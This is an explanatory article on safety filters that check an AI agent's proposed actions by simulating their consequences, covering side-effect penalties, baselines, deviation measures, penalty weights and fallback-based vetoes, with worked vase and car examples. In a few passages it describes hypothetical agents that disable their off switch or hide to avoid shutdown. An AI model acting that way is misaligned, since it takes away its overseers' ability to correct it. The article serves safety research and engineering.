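# Safety filters that judge an agent's actions by counterfactual simulation

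## What a counterfactual safety filter does

A counterfactual safety filter is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes before the action takes effect. It simulates what would probably happen if the action went ahead and a simple rule then made all further decisions in the system's place. The simulation is counterfactual because in reality the system would go on deciding for itself. Depending on the result, the filter allows the action, penalizes it, or replaces it with a different one. Engineers have built such filters into robots and fighter jets. AI safety researchers have proposed them to guard against capable machines doing damage that nobody thought to forbid.

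### A robot, a vase and a shortcut

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot is the *agent*, the system whose proposed actions the filter checks. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the robot, the box and the vase, and whether the vase is whole. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *Reward* is the score the agent is trained to maximize.

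Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step on the way. The route through the vase takes 6 steps and the route around it takes 8, so the shortcut earns 4 points and the detour earns 2. Breaking the vase loses no points, so an agent that has learned its task well will knock it over. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but as Amodei and colleagues point out, the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to list them all beforehand.

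To look ahead, a filter needs a *world model*, a simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers can write one by hand from the laws of motion, or a neural network can learn one from data. Applying the model repeatedly, with a policy choosing each action, produces a *rollout*, which is a simulated sequence of future states. The number of steps is the *horizon*. The filter's conclusions depend on these predictions, which can be wrong. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) note in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that learned world models let robots plan from camera images but are prone to hallucinations. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that even a good hand-built model may lose accuracy as the horizon grows.

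### The loop

Suppose the robot is one step away from the vase and the agent proposes to move forward. The filter copies the current state into the world model and simulates the proposed action there. A *fixed policy*, which can be any policy set in advance, then replaces the agent in the simulation. The simplest choice is the *no-op policy*, which does nothing at every step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op action as one with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rollout continues to the horizon, and the simulated vase tips, falls and breaks. A scoring rule turns the outcome into a number or a yes-or-no verdict, and the filter acts on it. After the robot moves, the filter repeats the procedure from the new state.

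Predicting only the next state would take less computation, but it would miss damage that appears later. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact one step later, but two steps after that it reaches the end of the belt and smashes. The filter has to simulate far enough ahead to connect the breakage to the point when the agent could still have acted differently.

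Filters differ in what they do with an action that scores badly. Many switch to the fixed policy. Others look for the smallest change to the proposed action that makes it acceptable. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) does this with a library of fixed policies, simulated in parallel, so that another maneuver is available when one becomes unsuitable. The filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), which checks a robot arm's moves in simulation, first tries other candidate actions and keeps a fixed maneuver as the last resort. Its lookahead took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when the original proposal passed and 5 to 8 seconds when it did not, while each decision covered only a quarter of a second of robot motion.

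### Why the agent drops out of its own simulation

Running the agent's own policy in the world model would simulate the system that will actually act, but one difficulty is that the agent's future behavior may be unknown. An agent that is still learning will change its policy, and a human pilot has no policy that anyone could copy into a simulator. For Hobbs and colleagues, a main attraction of the approach in engineering is that the safety mechanism works without information about how the main controller reaches its decisions. Engineers can therefore verify the mechanism once and keep it unchanged when the main controller changes.

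The other difficulty is that simulating the agent's own policy means trusting the agent. If the robot speeds up toward the vase because its policy includes a swerve at the last moment, a rollout of that policy would show the swerve, and the action would pass. But if the filter is there because the agent may misbehave, a forecast that relies on its good behavior is of little use. A rollout in which the robot brakes right after speeding up shows whether the vase survives even if the swerve never happens.

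Substituting a fixed policy for the agent's own also helps when the filter compares two futures. Both rollouts start from the same state, one with the proposed action and the other with a no-op, and the same fixed policy then takes over in both. If the world model is deterministic, any difference between the futures is due to that one action. Otherwise, the filter has to compare averages or probabilities. If the agent's own policy took over instead, its later actions would also make the futures differ. The agent might sweep up the shards after stepping into the vase, but go on to mop the corridor after the no-op, so the difference would no longer measure the effect of the step alone.

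One drawback is that the simulated future usually will not occur, because the agent will not actually freeze after its next action. Freezing can also be harmful. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot carrying a heavy box, for which a sudden halt "may be anything but passive". The choice of fixed policy therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on what the simulation is for.

### Penalty and veto

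A *penalty* measures how much an action changes the future. The filter compares the future after the action with a *baseline*, the simulated state or future without it. The fixed policy is normally the no-op policy. A formula called the *deviation measure* turns the difference into a number, and a *penalty weight*, written β, sets how heavily that number counts against the reward. If the vase would have fallen over anyway, it lies broken in both futures and adds no penalty. If only the robot's step breaks it, the agent is penalized, and in the example any penalty above 2 points makes the detour the better route. The word "filter" is a little loose here, because in the version of Krakovna and colleagues the penalty goes into the reward from which the agent learns, so the agent learns to propose different actions rather than having its actions blocked.

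A *veto* is the filter's refusal to let an action through, and it depends on whether the system can still be kept safe after that action. The filter needs only one simulated rollout to check this. In the rollout, the proposed action is followed by a *fallback policy*, which is fixed and designed to bring the system to safety, such as by braking to a stop. The *safety monitor*, the part of the filter that scores the action, checks whether the fallback succeeds. In the current formulation of Mootz and colleagues, the filter accepts an action if the fallback policy, starting from the state the action leads to, avoids every failure up to the horizon and ends somewhere it can remain without failing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash, so the filter should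 have stepped in much earlier.

A penalty uses the fixed policy only as a baseline for comparison, so the policy never has to run outside the simulation. In a veto, it is a backup controller that must be ready to take over. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the engineering work, observes that the fallback may still never run, but the filter preserves the option of using it. If the last accepted action left the fallback able to keep the system safe, the filter can safely refuse the next one, and the same reasoning applies at each step, provided the world model is right.

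Vetoes and penalties also require the designer to specify different things. A veto needs a list of failures, and if "broken vase" is not on it, the veto may let a robot run over a vase as long as the robot can still brake safely afterwards. A penalty needs no such list, which is why it appeals to people worried about unforeseen damage. It does need a sensible way to measure change, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on how the state is described. For example, a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing.

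A penalty and a strict rule also handle conflicts with the task differently. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs. Under a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward. Hsu and colleagues have drones and cars in mind, and there the strictness is intended, because no gain in performance should justify a crash. A penalty is therefore a poor guard against catastrophe unless its designer has capped the reward or set the penalty's weight high enough that the agent can't come out ahead by causing one.

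### Two separate origins

The penalty came out of worries about very powerful AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong published a blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, asking for help in defining an AI whose existence would make little difference to the world. To describe the world without the AI, he imagined sending its source code through a wire, where a random event has a small probability of erasing it. The probable futures in which the code arrives can then be compared with those in which it doesn't. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) kept the wire, but it now runs through an unstable gas and carries the signal that turns the AI on. They suggested comparing the two cases on millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly seize control of much without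 changing some of these variables.

Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong's post with an informal version of the problem and applied it to reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. They first considered penalizing any distance between the present state and the initial one, but rejected this because the agent would then resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. They then proposed comparing the future under the agent's current policy with the future under a hypothetical null policy, such as standing still. This comparison was meant to isolate the changes due to the agent.

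Neither proposal quite matches the loop described above. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the event that the AI never came on, which involves no policy. In *Concrete Problems*, the fixed policy governs one future and the agent's own policy governs the other. Krakovna and colleagues, building partly on work by Turner and others, later proposed the arrangement in which the no-op policy follows the action in one rollout and replaces it in the other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) classes both early proposals as using an "inaction" baseline and notes that they share a problem, since doing nothing can itself lead to a bad outcome, and staying close to that outcome is then not desirable.

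The veto is older and began in factory maintenance. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe plants that kept outdated control software for years because one bug in an upgrade could halt production. Their Simplex architecture lets new software run while other components monitor it, with an optional safety controller in reserve. In a demonstration, they invited audience members to add bugs to a program while it was balancing an inverted pendulum. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before.

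That early design checked the observed state of the plant against set limits. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explicitly describes looking ahead, with the system rejecting a command if the resulting state might be unstable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the Boeing 747, can handle. The Simplex pattern is still in use. In 2025, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues presented it with three components, one of which is a simple, formally verified controller. Engineers now call the wider family *runtime assurance*. Some methods in this family compute all the safe states beforehand and simulate nothing during operation. Hobbs and colleagues favor simulating the backup controller during operation when the system is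 too complex to compute those states in advance or its environment keeps changing.

*Concrete Problems* comes close to connecting the two lines of work. Because the null action can be unsafe, as in the heavy box example, the paper suggests replacing it with a policy known to be safe though not very good at the task. It compares this to reachability analysis, a control engineering method that it describes as optimizing performance on condition that a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region. The veto enforces essentially the same condition.

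### How this differs from a content classifier

Content classifiers, the kind of filter that chatbots have made more familiar, label text or images acceptable or not without simulating what will happen once the output is used. This works well when the content itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, but badly for physical actions. The command "Move forward one meter" contains nothing objectionable, and whether it breaks a vase depends on where the vase is. Mootz and colleagues show this with two scenes from a navigation task that differ only in the position of one block. The same push on a rolling ball is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The same problem arises when language-model agents issue commands to delete files or send messages.

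Sha made a related distinction between correctness and safety for ordinary software. If an untrusted program sorts a list, a short trusted program can check that the result is in order. There may be no way to tell whether a command to a machine is correct, but Sha argues that it can still be safe to execute if one can determine that the resulting state stays within the margin of stability.

The distinction is less clear when a classifier learns from simulations. In the filters that Mootz and colleagues compare, the rollouts happen beforehand. Each rollout records whether the fallback policy recovered after a given action, and a classifier learns from those records. During operation, the classifier scores actions without a rollout. The score still represents the result of a simulation, so such a filter belongs with the vetoes. But if a safe scene and a dangerous one look the same in the robot's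 internal representation, the classifier gives them the same verdict.

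## Building a penalty from the difference between two simulated futures

In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty reduces the agent's reward at every step:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

where r is the task reward, s is the state that the action led to, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the penalty weight. Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed a formula of the same shape, with one term for the AI's goal and another for its impact on the world as a whole.

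Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the baseline, the measure and the weight as separate design decisions. This separation is useful because a designer can combine almost any baseline with almost any measure. It also makes it easier to identify which decision is responsible when a penalty encourages strange behavior.

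### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began its task. It requires no simulation, and it works when only the agent changes the world. When other things change it too, the penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes.

A penalty can cause *interference*, in which the agent prevents changes it did not cause because they would count against it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end eats the dish when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Getting there takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way, so the task itself gives it no reason to touch the dish. A penalty that counts lost possibilities can give it one, because once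 the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is uneaten. The agent can avoid this penalty by pushing the dish off the belt before it reaches the person.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so the agent's score depends only on the side-effect term. If some policy then scores better than the no-op policy, the term gives the agent an incentive to interfere. In the restaurant example, with the starting state as the baseline, removing the sushi scores better than doing nothing.

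The *inaction baseline* removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had followed the no-op policy from the start. The person eats the sushi in that simulated world too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal.

However, suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent loses points for it at every remaining step of the 20-step episode. The agent can stop the losses by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, and it still keeps the 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, because the agent undoes effects of its own actions to return to the baseline.

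*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The simulation keeps everything before the latest action as it happened and replaces only that action with a no-op. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the comparison is with a world in which the vase is still on it. Any penalty for the difference applies only once, in the same step as the reward. At the next step the vase is off the belt in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the action and its replacement are identical.

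Turner and colleagues also state the assumption behind each baseline. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that things were already well arranged when the agent arrived. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way would arrange them well. One who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so each new situation can serve as the next point of comparison.

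### Delayed damage, and why the stepwise baseline needs rollouts

Restarting the baseline from the current state at every step misses delayed damage, as in the earlier case of the vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt. If the agent takes the vase from a table and it breaks after two steps, the vase is still whole right after the action, just as it is in the baseline, where it remains on the table. At the next step, the new baseline starts with the vase already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the comparison never shows a difference. The inaction baseline avoids this problem because the vase stays on the table throughout that simulation, so the damage counts as soon as it occurs.

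The remedy is the pair of no-op rollouts described earlier. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use the whole rollout. They give each state a value V and define the *rollout value* as a weighted average over the simulated future:

RV = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + γ³V₃ + …)

Here V₀ is the value of the state right after the action, V₁ is the value one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1, so a future in which the value is always 1 has a rollout value of 1.

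For the vase on the belt, let the value be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, it is intact at steps 0 and 1 and broken from step 2 onwards, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays on the table and the rollout value is 1. The difference is 0.81, which gives a penalty of 8.1. If putting the vase on the belt earns a task reward of 5, the agent's net reward is −3.1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Without rollouts, the vase is intact in both states the filter compares, so the penalty is zero and the agent receives the full reward of 5.

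The result depends on how long the damage takes. If the vase needed ten steps to reach the end of the belt, the difference would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The penalty would then be 3.5, and the agent would do better by sacrificing the vase. Raising γ to 0.99 would bring the penalty back to about 9. Choosing γ therefore partly determines how much distant damage counts, as choosing a horizon does.

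A penalty based on what the agent could still achieve can still need rollouts, even though the measure already looks ahead. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut off permanently unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps, with a penalty based on its ability to stay on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the penalty compares this with waiting one step. After waiting, the agent could still disable the switch at the second step, so its ability to stay on would be almost as great. They calculate a penalty of 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default discount factor of γ = 0.996. A no-op rollout restores the larger penalty because the simulated agent keeps waiting until it is shut off.

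Keeping the agent passive in both futures also has a drawback, because the agent cannot follow up on its action. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps and then, in the rollout, cannot prepare for its landing. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current one, though using the current policy would bring back the difficulties of relying on the agent's future behavior.

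### The deviation measure

The most direct way to measure change is to compare features of the two worlds, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their millions of variables. Their simplest measure compares the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with it off, and takes the largest difference. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a different feature-based measure used by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues. This measure penalizes the agent at each step for the change in distance from the baseline since the previous step. Over an episode these changes cancel, leaving only the distance at the end, so an agent can make a temporary mess without a net penalty if it cleans up before the episode ends.

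*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that feature distances do not distinguish between moving a box and wedging it irreversibly in a corner. The other measures depend on what remains possible afterwards.

**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues first define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

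R(x, y) = γᵣᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y and γᵣ is another discount factor. If chance plays a part, R is the expected value under the best policy for getting to y. Reachability is 1 when x and y are the same state and 0 when there is no way from one to the other. The measure is then

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s, b)

With γᵣ = 0.99, a change that takes three steps to reverse has a deviation of about 0.03. With γᵣ = 1, any change that the agent can reverse with certainty incurs no penalty, however long the reversal takes.

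An irreversible change always gets the maximum deviation of 1. This produces *magnitude insensitivity*, because the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible action, the penalty no longer discourages anything worse. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a small world in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. It can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting position. The deviation is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

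**Relative reachability** considers every state that the agent could have reached from the baseline and measures how much harder it has become to get there:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Pushing the box into the corner now receives a larger penalty, because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break but not repair. The agent can reach four states from the starting state: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γᵣ = 1, breaking the first vase makes two of these unreachable, the one with both vases whole and the one with only the second broken, so the deviation from the starting state is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both vases leaves only one of the four states reachable, so the deviation is 0.75. The unreachability measure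 gives 1 in both cases.

This improvement is smaller than it looks. With a hundred vases of this kind, breaking the first still rules out half of all the states, breaking the second rules out half of what remains, and so on. Breaking all hundred therefore gives a deviation just below 1, only about twice the deviation for breaking one. Once an agent has broken ten, breaking an eleventh barely raises the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights. Computing the measure exactly also requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, which they consider feasible only in very small worlds.

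**Attainable utility** replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, each of which scores states or actions according to some goal other than the task. V is the highest discounted total that the agent could earn from a given state if it pursued that goal alone:

d(s, b) = average over the auxiliary goals of |V(b) − V(s)|

Turner and colleagues defined the original version in terms of actions. For each auxiliary goal, they compare the reward the agent could earn by first taking the proposed action with the reward it could earn by first doing nothing, then add up the differences. Spilled paint interferes with any goal that involves a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. A penalty based on a large sample of goals, even random ones, should therefore reflect most kinds of serious damage, so nobody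 needs to know which goals matter. This version also takes less computation, since the agent learns one set of values per goal rather than a figure for every pair of states.

Relative reachability is closely related. The two measures coincide under certain conditions if each state has one auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and only decreases in value count. Krakovna and colleagues place both in a family of *value-difference measures*, which are weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. These measures differ in their sources of value and in how gains are counted.

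**The future-task reward** is a bonus rather than a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. So the agent is rewarded for the tasks it could still carry out, where each task is to reach some goal state.

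Credit for future tasks alone would lead straight back to the sushi restaurant, since any task that involves the sushi becomes impossible once someone has eaten it. The authors therefore simulate a second agent that has followed the no-op policy so far. Both agents now set out for the goal state of the same future task, and the credit depends on the slower of the two:

bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))

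F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps needed to complete it from the agent's state s or from the baseline state b. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. In a world with randomness, the formula uses expected values.

Suppose a future task takes five steps from the baseline. With γ = 0.9, it contributes 0.59 before the other factors apply. If the agent's actions have made the task harder, so that it now takes eight steps, the contribution falls to 0.43. If they have made it easier, so that it takes three, the contribution stays at 0.59. A task that is impossible from the baseline contributes nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent no longer has a reason to save the sushi.

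The formula also allows a short proof that the bonus creates no incentive to interfere in a deterministic world. The slower of the two agents is never faster than the one starting from the baseline, so no policy can earn a larger bonus than the no-op policy. In that setting, the bonus produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

Randomness complicates the comparison between futures. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over all possible futures does not capture both requirements. The agent would have to compare its own future with a no-op future in which chance events turned out the same way, and they do not know how to do that outside a simulator.

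The future-task reward uses the inaction baseline, even though that baseline can encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects. The reward's designers argue that some offsetting is welcome, such as closing a door the agent has opened, and that the task reward should specify which results the agent must leave in place. If the agent earned points for every step at which the vase was intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt, it would have no reason to put the vase back.

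### Penalizing losses or all change

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. A designer can use either rule with either measure.

Turner and colleagues use the example of shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable. Suppose the people in charge are about to switch the agent off to correct a mistake, and it could hide in the factory. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so hiding raises its ability to pursue almost any goal above the baseline. Hiding would incur a large penalty if all changes in ability count, but none if only losses do.

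The stricter rule also discourages improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent has put the vase on the belt, has received the 8.1-point penalty and now has one step in which to take it off. If it does, the rollout value is 1. If it does nothing, the vase stays intact for one more step and then breaks, which gives 0.1. The difference is 0.9, so a penalty on all change penalizes the agent 9 points for correcting its own mistake. A penalty on losses adds nothing for the correction, but it doesn't cancel the earlier 8.1 points either, so the agent has no incentive to take the vase off.

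Whether the penalty counts gains as well as losses also affects offsetting. Under the inaction baseline, relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 and a penalty on losses only does not penalize taking the vase off the belt, because that action is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. If gains count too, the measure penalizes the rescue itself, and the agent again has a reason to put the vase back.

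### Setting the penalty weight

In the example of the vase on the belt, the penalty outweighs the reward of 5 if β is greater than 5 ÷ 0.81, or about 6.2. If the agent's real work earns 20 points and unavoidably causes a deviation of 0.5, the agent will stop working when β is above 40. Any value between 6.2 and 40 rules out the shortcut while allowing the work.

Such a range exists only if the harmful action earns less reward per unit of measured change than the useful one. Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which no value of the weight β helps, because the fault lies in the deviation measure. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One process produces a little waste, most of it toxic, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. A high weight stops production, and a lower one favors the toxic process.

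In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which took side effects into account. This is a fair way to find out what a measure can do at its best. But a designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect wouldn't have such a score, and one who had it could train the agent on it directly. The 2020 paper's more practical rule is to choose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task.

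Finding that weight in the real world may be risky. The cautious procedure is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a single reduction may take the agent straight from passive to unsafe. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when the weight is too low to be safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

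The weight also has to convert units. If the designer multiplies all task rewards by ten, β must be ten times as large to have the same effect. The scale of the auxiliary rewards is also arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals if it did nothing in the current step. This makes the weight easier to interpret. In their small test worlds, for example, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal. The penalty before scaling then equals the divisor, so the scaled penalty is 1. Since reaching the goal earns 1 point, the agent is left with 1 − β. At their default weight of 0.67 it still gains 0.33, but at any weight above 1 it is better off never finishing.

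In 2020, Turner and colleagues dropped this scaling for larger worlds and took a plain average over the auxiliary goals. They also raised the penalty's weight gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1 in the standard setting. When they raised it far beyond 0.1, the agent learned not to move.

### Using the number in training or at run time

An agent trained with the penalty in its reward can later act without a simulator, but nothing then checks its actions. As Turner and colleagues note, it can also do serious damage while it is learning. *RLVP* (2026) also subtracts penalties from the reward when training language-model agents, but it penalizes them for breaking checkable rules, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it, and does not compare futures.

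A filter can also compute the deviation at run time, for an agent trained in some other way, and block any action whose deviation exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5, the filter would stop the agent from putting the vase on the belt, which has a deviation of 0.81. It would do so even for a reward of 500, because the reward and the weight β no longer affect the decision. According to Naiff and Goel, an advantage of a fixed tolerance is that the measure has to be accurate only for small changes, as long as it is good enough elsewhere to steer the agent back toward them. But a fixed limit may not suit every situation. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes earlier controllers that allowed or blocked actions according to how reversible they were, because they used one threshold for all states and actions, and it needed retuning for each new environment.

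The other option is to rank several candidate actions by reward minus β times deviation. With β = 10, putting the vase on the belt scores −3.1 and doing nothing scores 0. If carrying the vase by hand earns 3 points and has a deviation of 0.05, it scores 2.5, and the filter selects it. As in training, this trades reward against caution, but the ranking covers only the actions available at that moment, so it cannot train the agent to avoid situations in which every option is bad.

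*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a ranking of this kind for language-model agents. Its penalty is modelled on attainable utility, but the values can come from any scoring system, such as smaller language models that act as overseers and rate each candidate action. The penalty is the sum, across overseers, of the difference between each one's score for the candidate and its score for a cautious baseline action. The method does not require a rollout, so the penalty reflects delayed damage only if the overseers' scores account for it.

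Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight during operation. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, and after each action the weight changes by

step size × (loss − acceptable rate)

where the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if it did not. With a step size of 0.3 and an acceptable rate of 5%, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one violation, so the weight stays level when one action in 20 is a violation.

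Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed the chosen rate, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof relies on a weight high enough that the baseline action always scores highest. This weight is the largest ratio of any candidate's advantage over the baseline action to its penalty, the same calculation that gave 6.2 for the vase. The guarantee requires that the baseline action is harmless, that every other candidate has a penalty above zero and that someone observes the loss after each action. A weaker guarantee holds when reports of the loss are noisy or delayed. They consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls only the long-run rate and raises the weight only after a violation.

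## Allowing an action only if a fallback policy could still recover

A penalty weight that rises only after a violation gives little protection when the first violation could be catastrophic. In such cases, engineers veto actions based on a list of outcomes that must never occur.

### Failures, and states that lead to them

The *failure set* contains every state the designer considers unacceptable. Hsu and colleagues mention cars that leave the highway, drones that fall out of the sky and robotic prostheses that force a joint past its range of motion. For a car approaching an obstacle, the failure set contains every state in which the car has hit the obstacle.

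Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a speeding car is two feet from a wall. The *safe set* therefore contains only the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact boundary of the safe set for straight-line braking. A car at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. The paper's car can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m at 20 m/s but only 10 m at 10 m/s. If it is 35 m from the obstacle, it is safe at 10 m/s but certain to crash at 20 m/s.

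Few systems have such a simple formula, so engineers usually work with a smaller set, the states from which one particular fallback policy can recover. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call this the *recoverable set* of that policy. If the car can only brake, the recoverable set of full braking equals the safe set. If it can also steer, the safe set is larger, because swerving may avoid some crashes that braking cannot.

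### The three parts of the filter

Hsu and colleagues divide every filter of this kind into a fallback policy, a safety monitor and an *intervention rule*, which determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action. They allow the monitor to reject harmless actions, but it may accept an action only if the fallback policy can keep the system safe afterwards.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes the same three parts for AI systems that talk to people. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends taking a bowl. The advice sounds harmless, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that simulated the rest of the conversation could change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

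### The rollout test

The most direct way to build a monitor is to simulate the recovery. Roboticists call the basic version *model predictive shielding*. At each decision, the filter goes through these steps:

1. Copy the current state into the world model and simulate the proposed action until the time of the next decision.
2. From then on, let the fallback policy choose every action in the simulation.
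3. Continue until the system reaches a known safe resting condition or the simulation reaches its horizon.
4. Accept the action if the system came to rest without entering the failure set. Otherwise, carry out the fallback policy's action instead.

A *resting condition* is a group of states, all outside the failure set, in which the fallback policy can keep the system indefinitely. For the car, it means standing still in front of the obstacle. If a simulation of a few seconds reaches the resting condition without a failure, the fallback policy can keep the system safe from then on. Without a resting condition, the simulation would show only that no failure occurs before the horizon, and the car might crash one step later.

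The horizon must be long enough for the recovery to finish. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a 3-second rollout would end with the car still moving, and the filter would reject the action. Hess and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that looks ahead 30 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The car must be able to stop within those 1.5 seconds, so the filter limits it to 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road.

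Now suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle. The filter decides every 0.5 seconds, and the fallback policy is full braking at 5 m/s². The agent might propose holding its speed or accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Proposed action | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | Accept |
| Accelerate | 21 m/s | 39.75 m | 44.1 m | Veto |

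If the agent holds its speed, the car is 40 m from the obstacle at the next decision. Holding speed again would leave 30 m when the car needs 40 m to stop, so the filter vetoes that and brakes. Half a second later the car is moving at 17.5 m/s and has about 30.6 m left, which is exactly its stopping distance. From then on only full braking passes the test, and the car comes to rest just as it reaches the obstacle. A practical filter would add a safety margin.

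### Why a tested recovery is always available

A short proof by induction establishes the guarantee. It shows that at every decision, the fallback policy could take over immediately and bring the system to rest without a failure. The proof assumes this is true when the agent starts. The next decision can then go one of two ways.

If the filter accepts the agent's action, the system moves to the state that the simulation predicted. The fallback policy recovered from that state in the rest of the simulation, so recovery is still possible.

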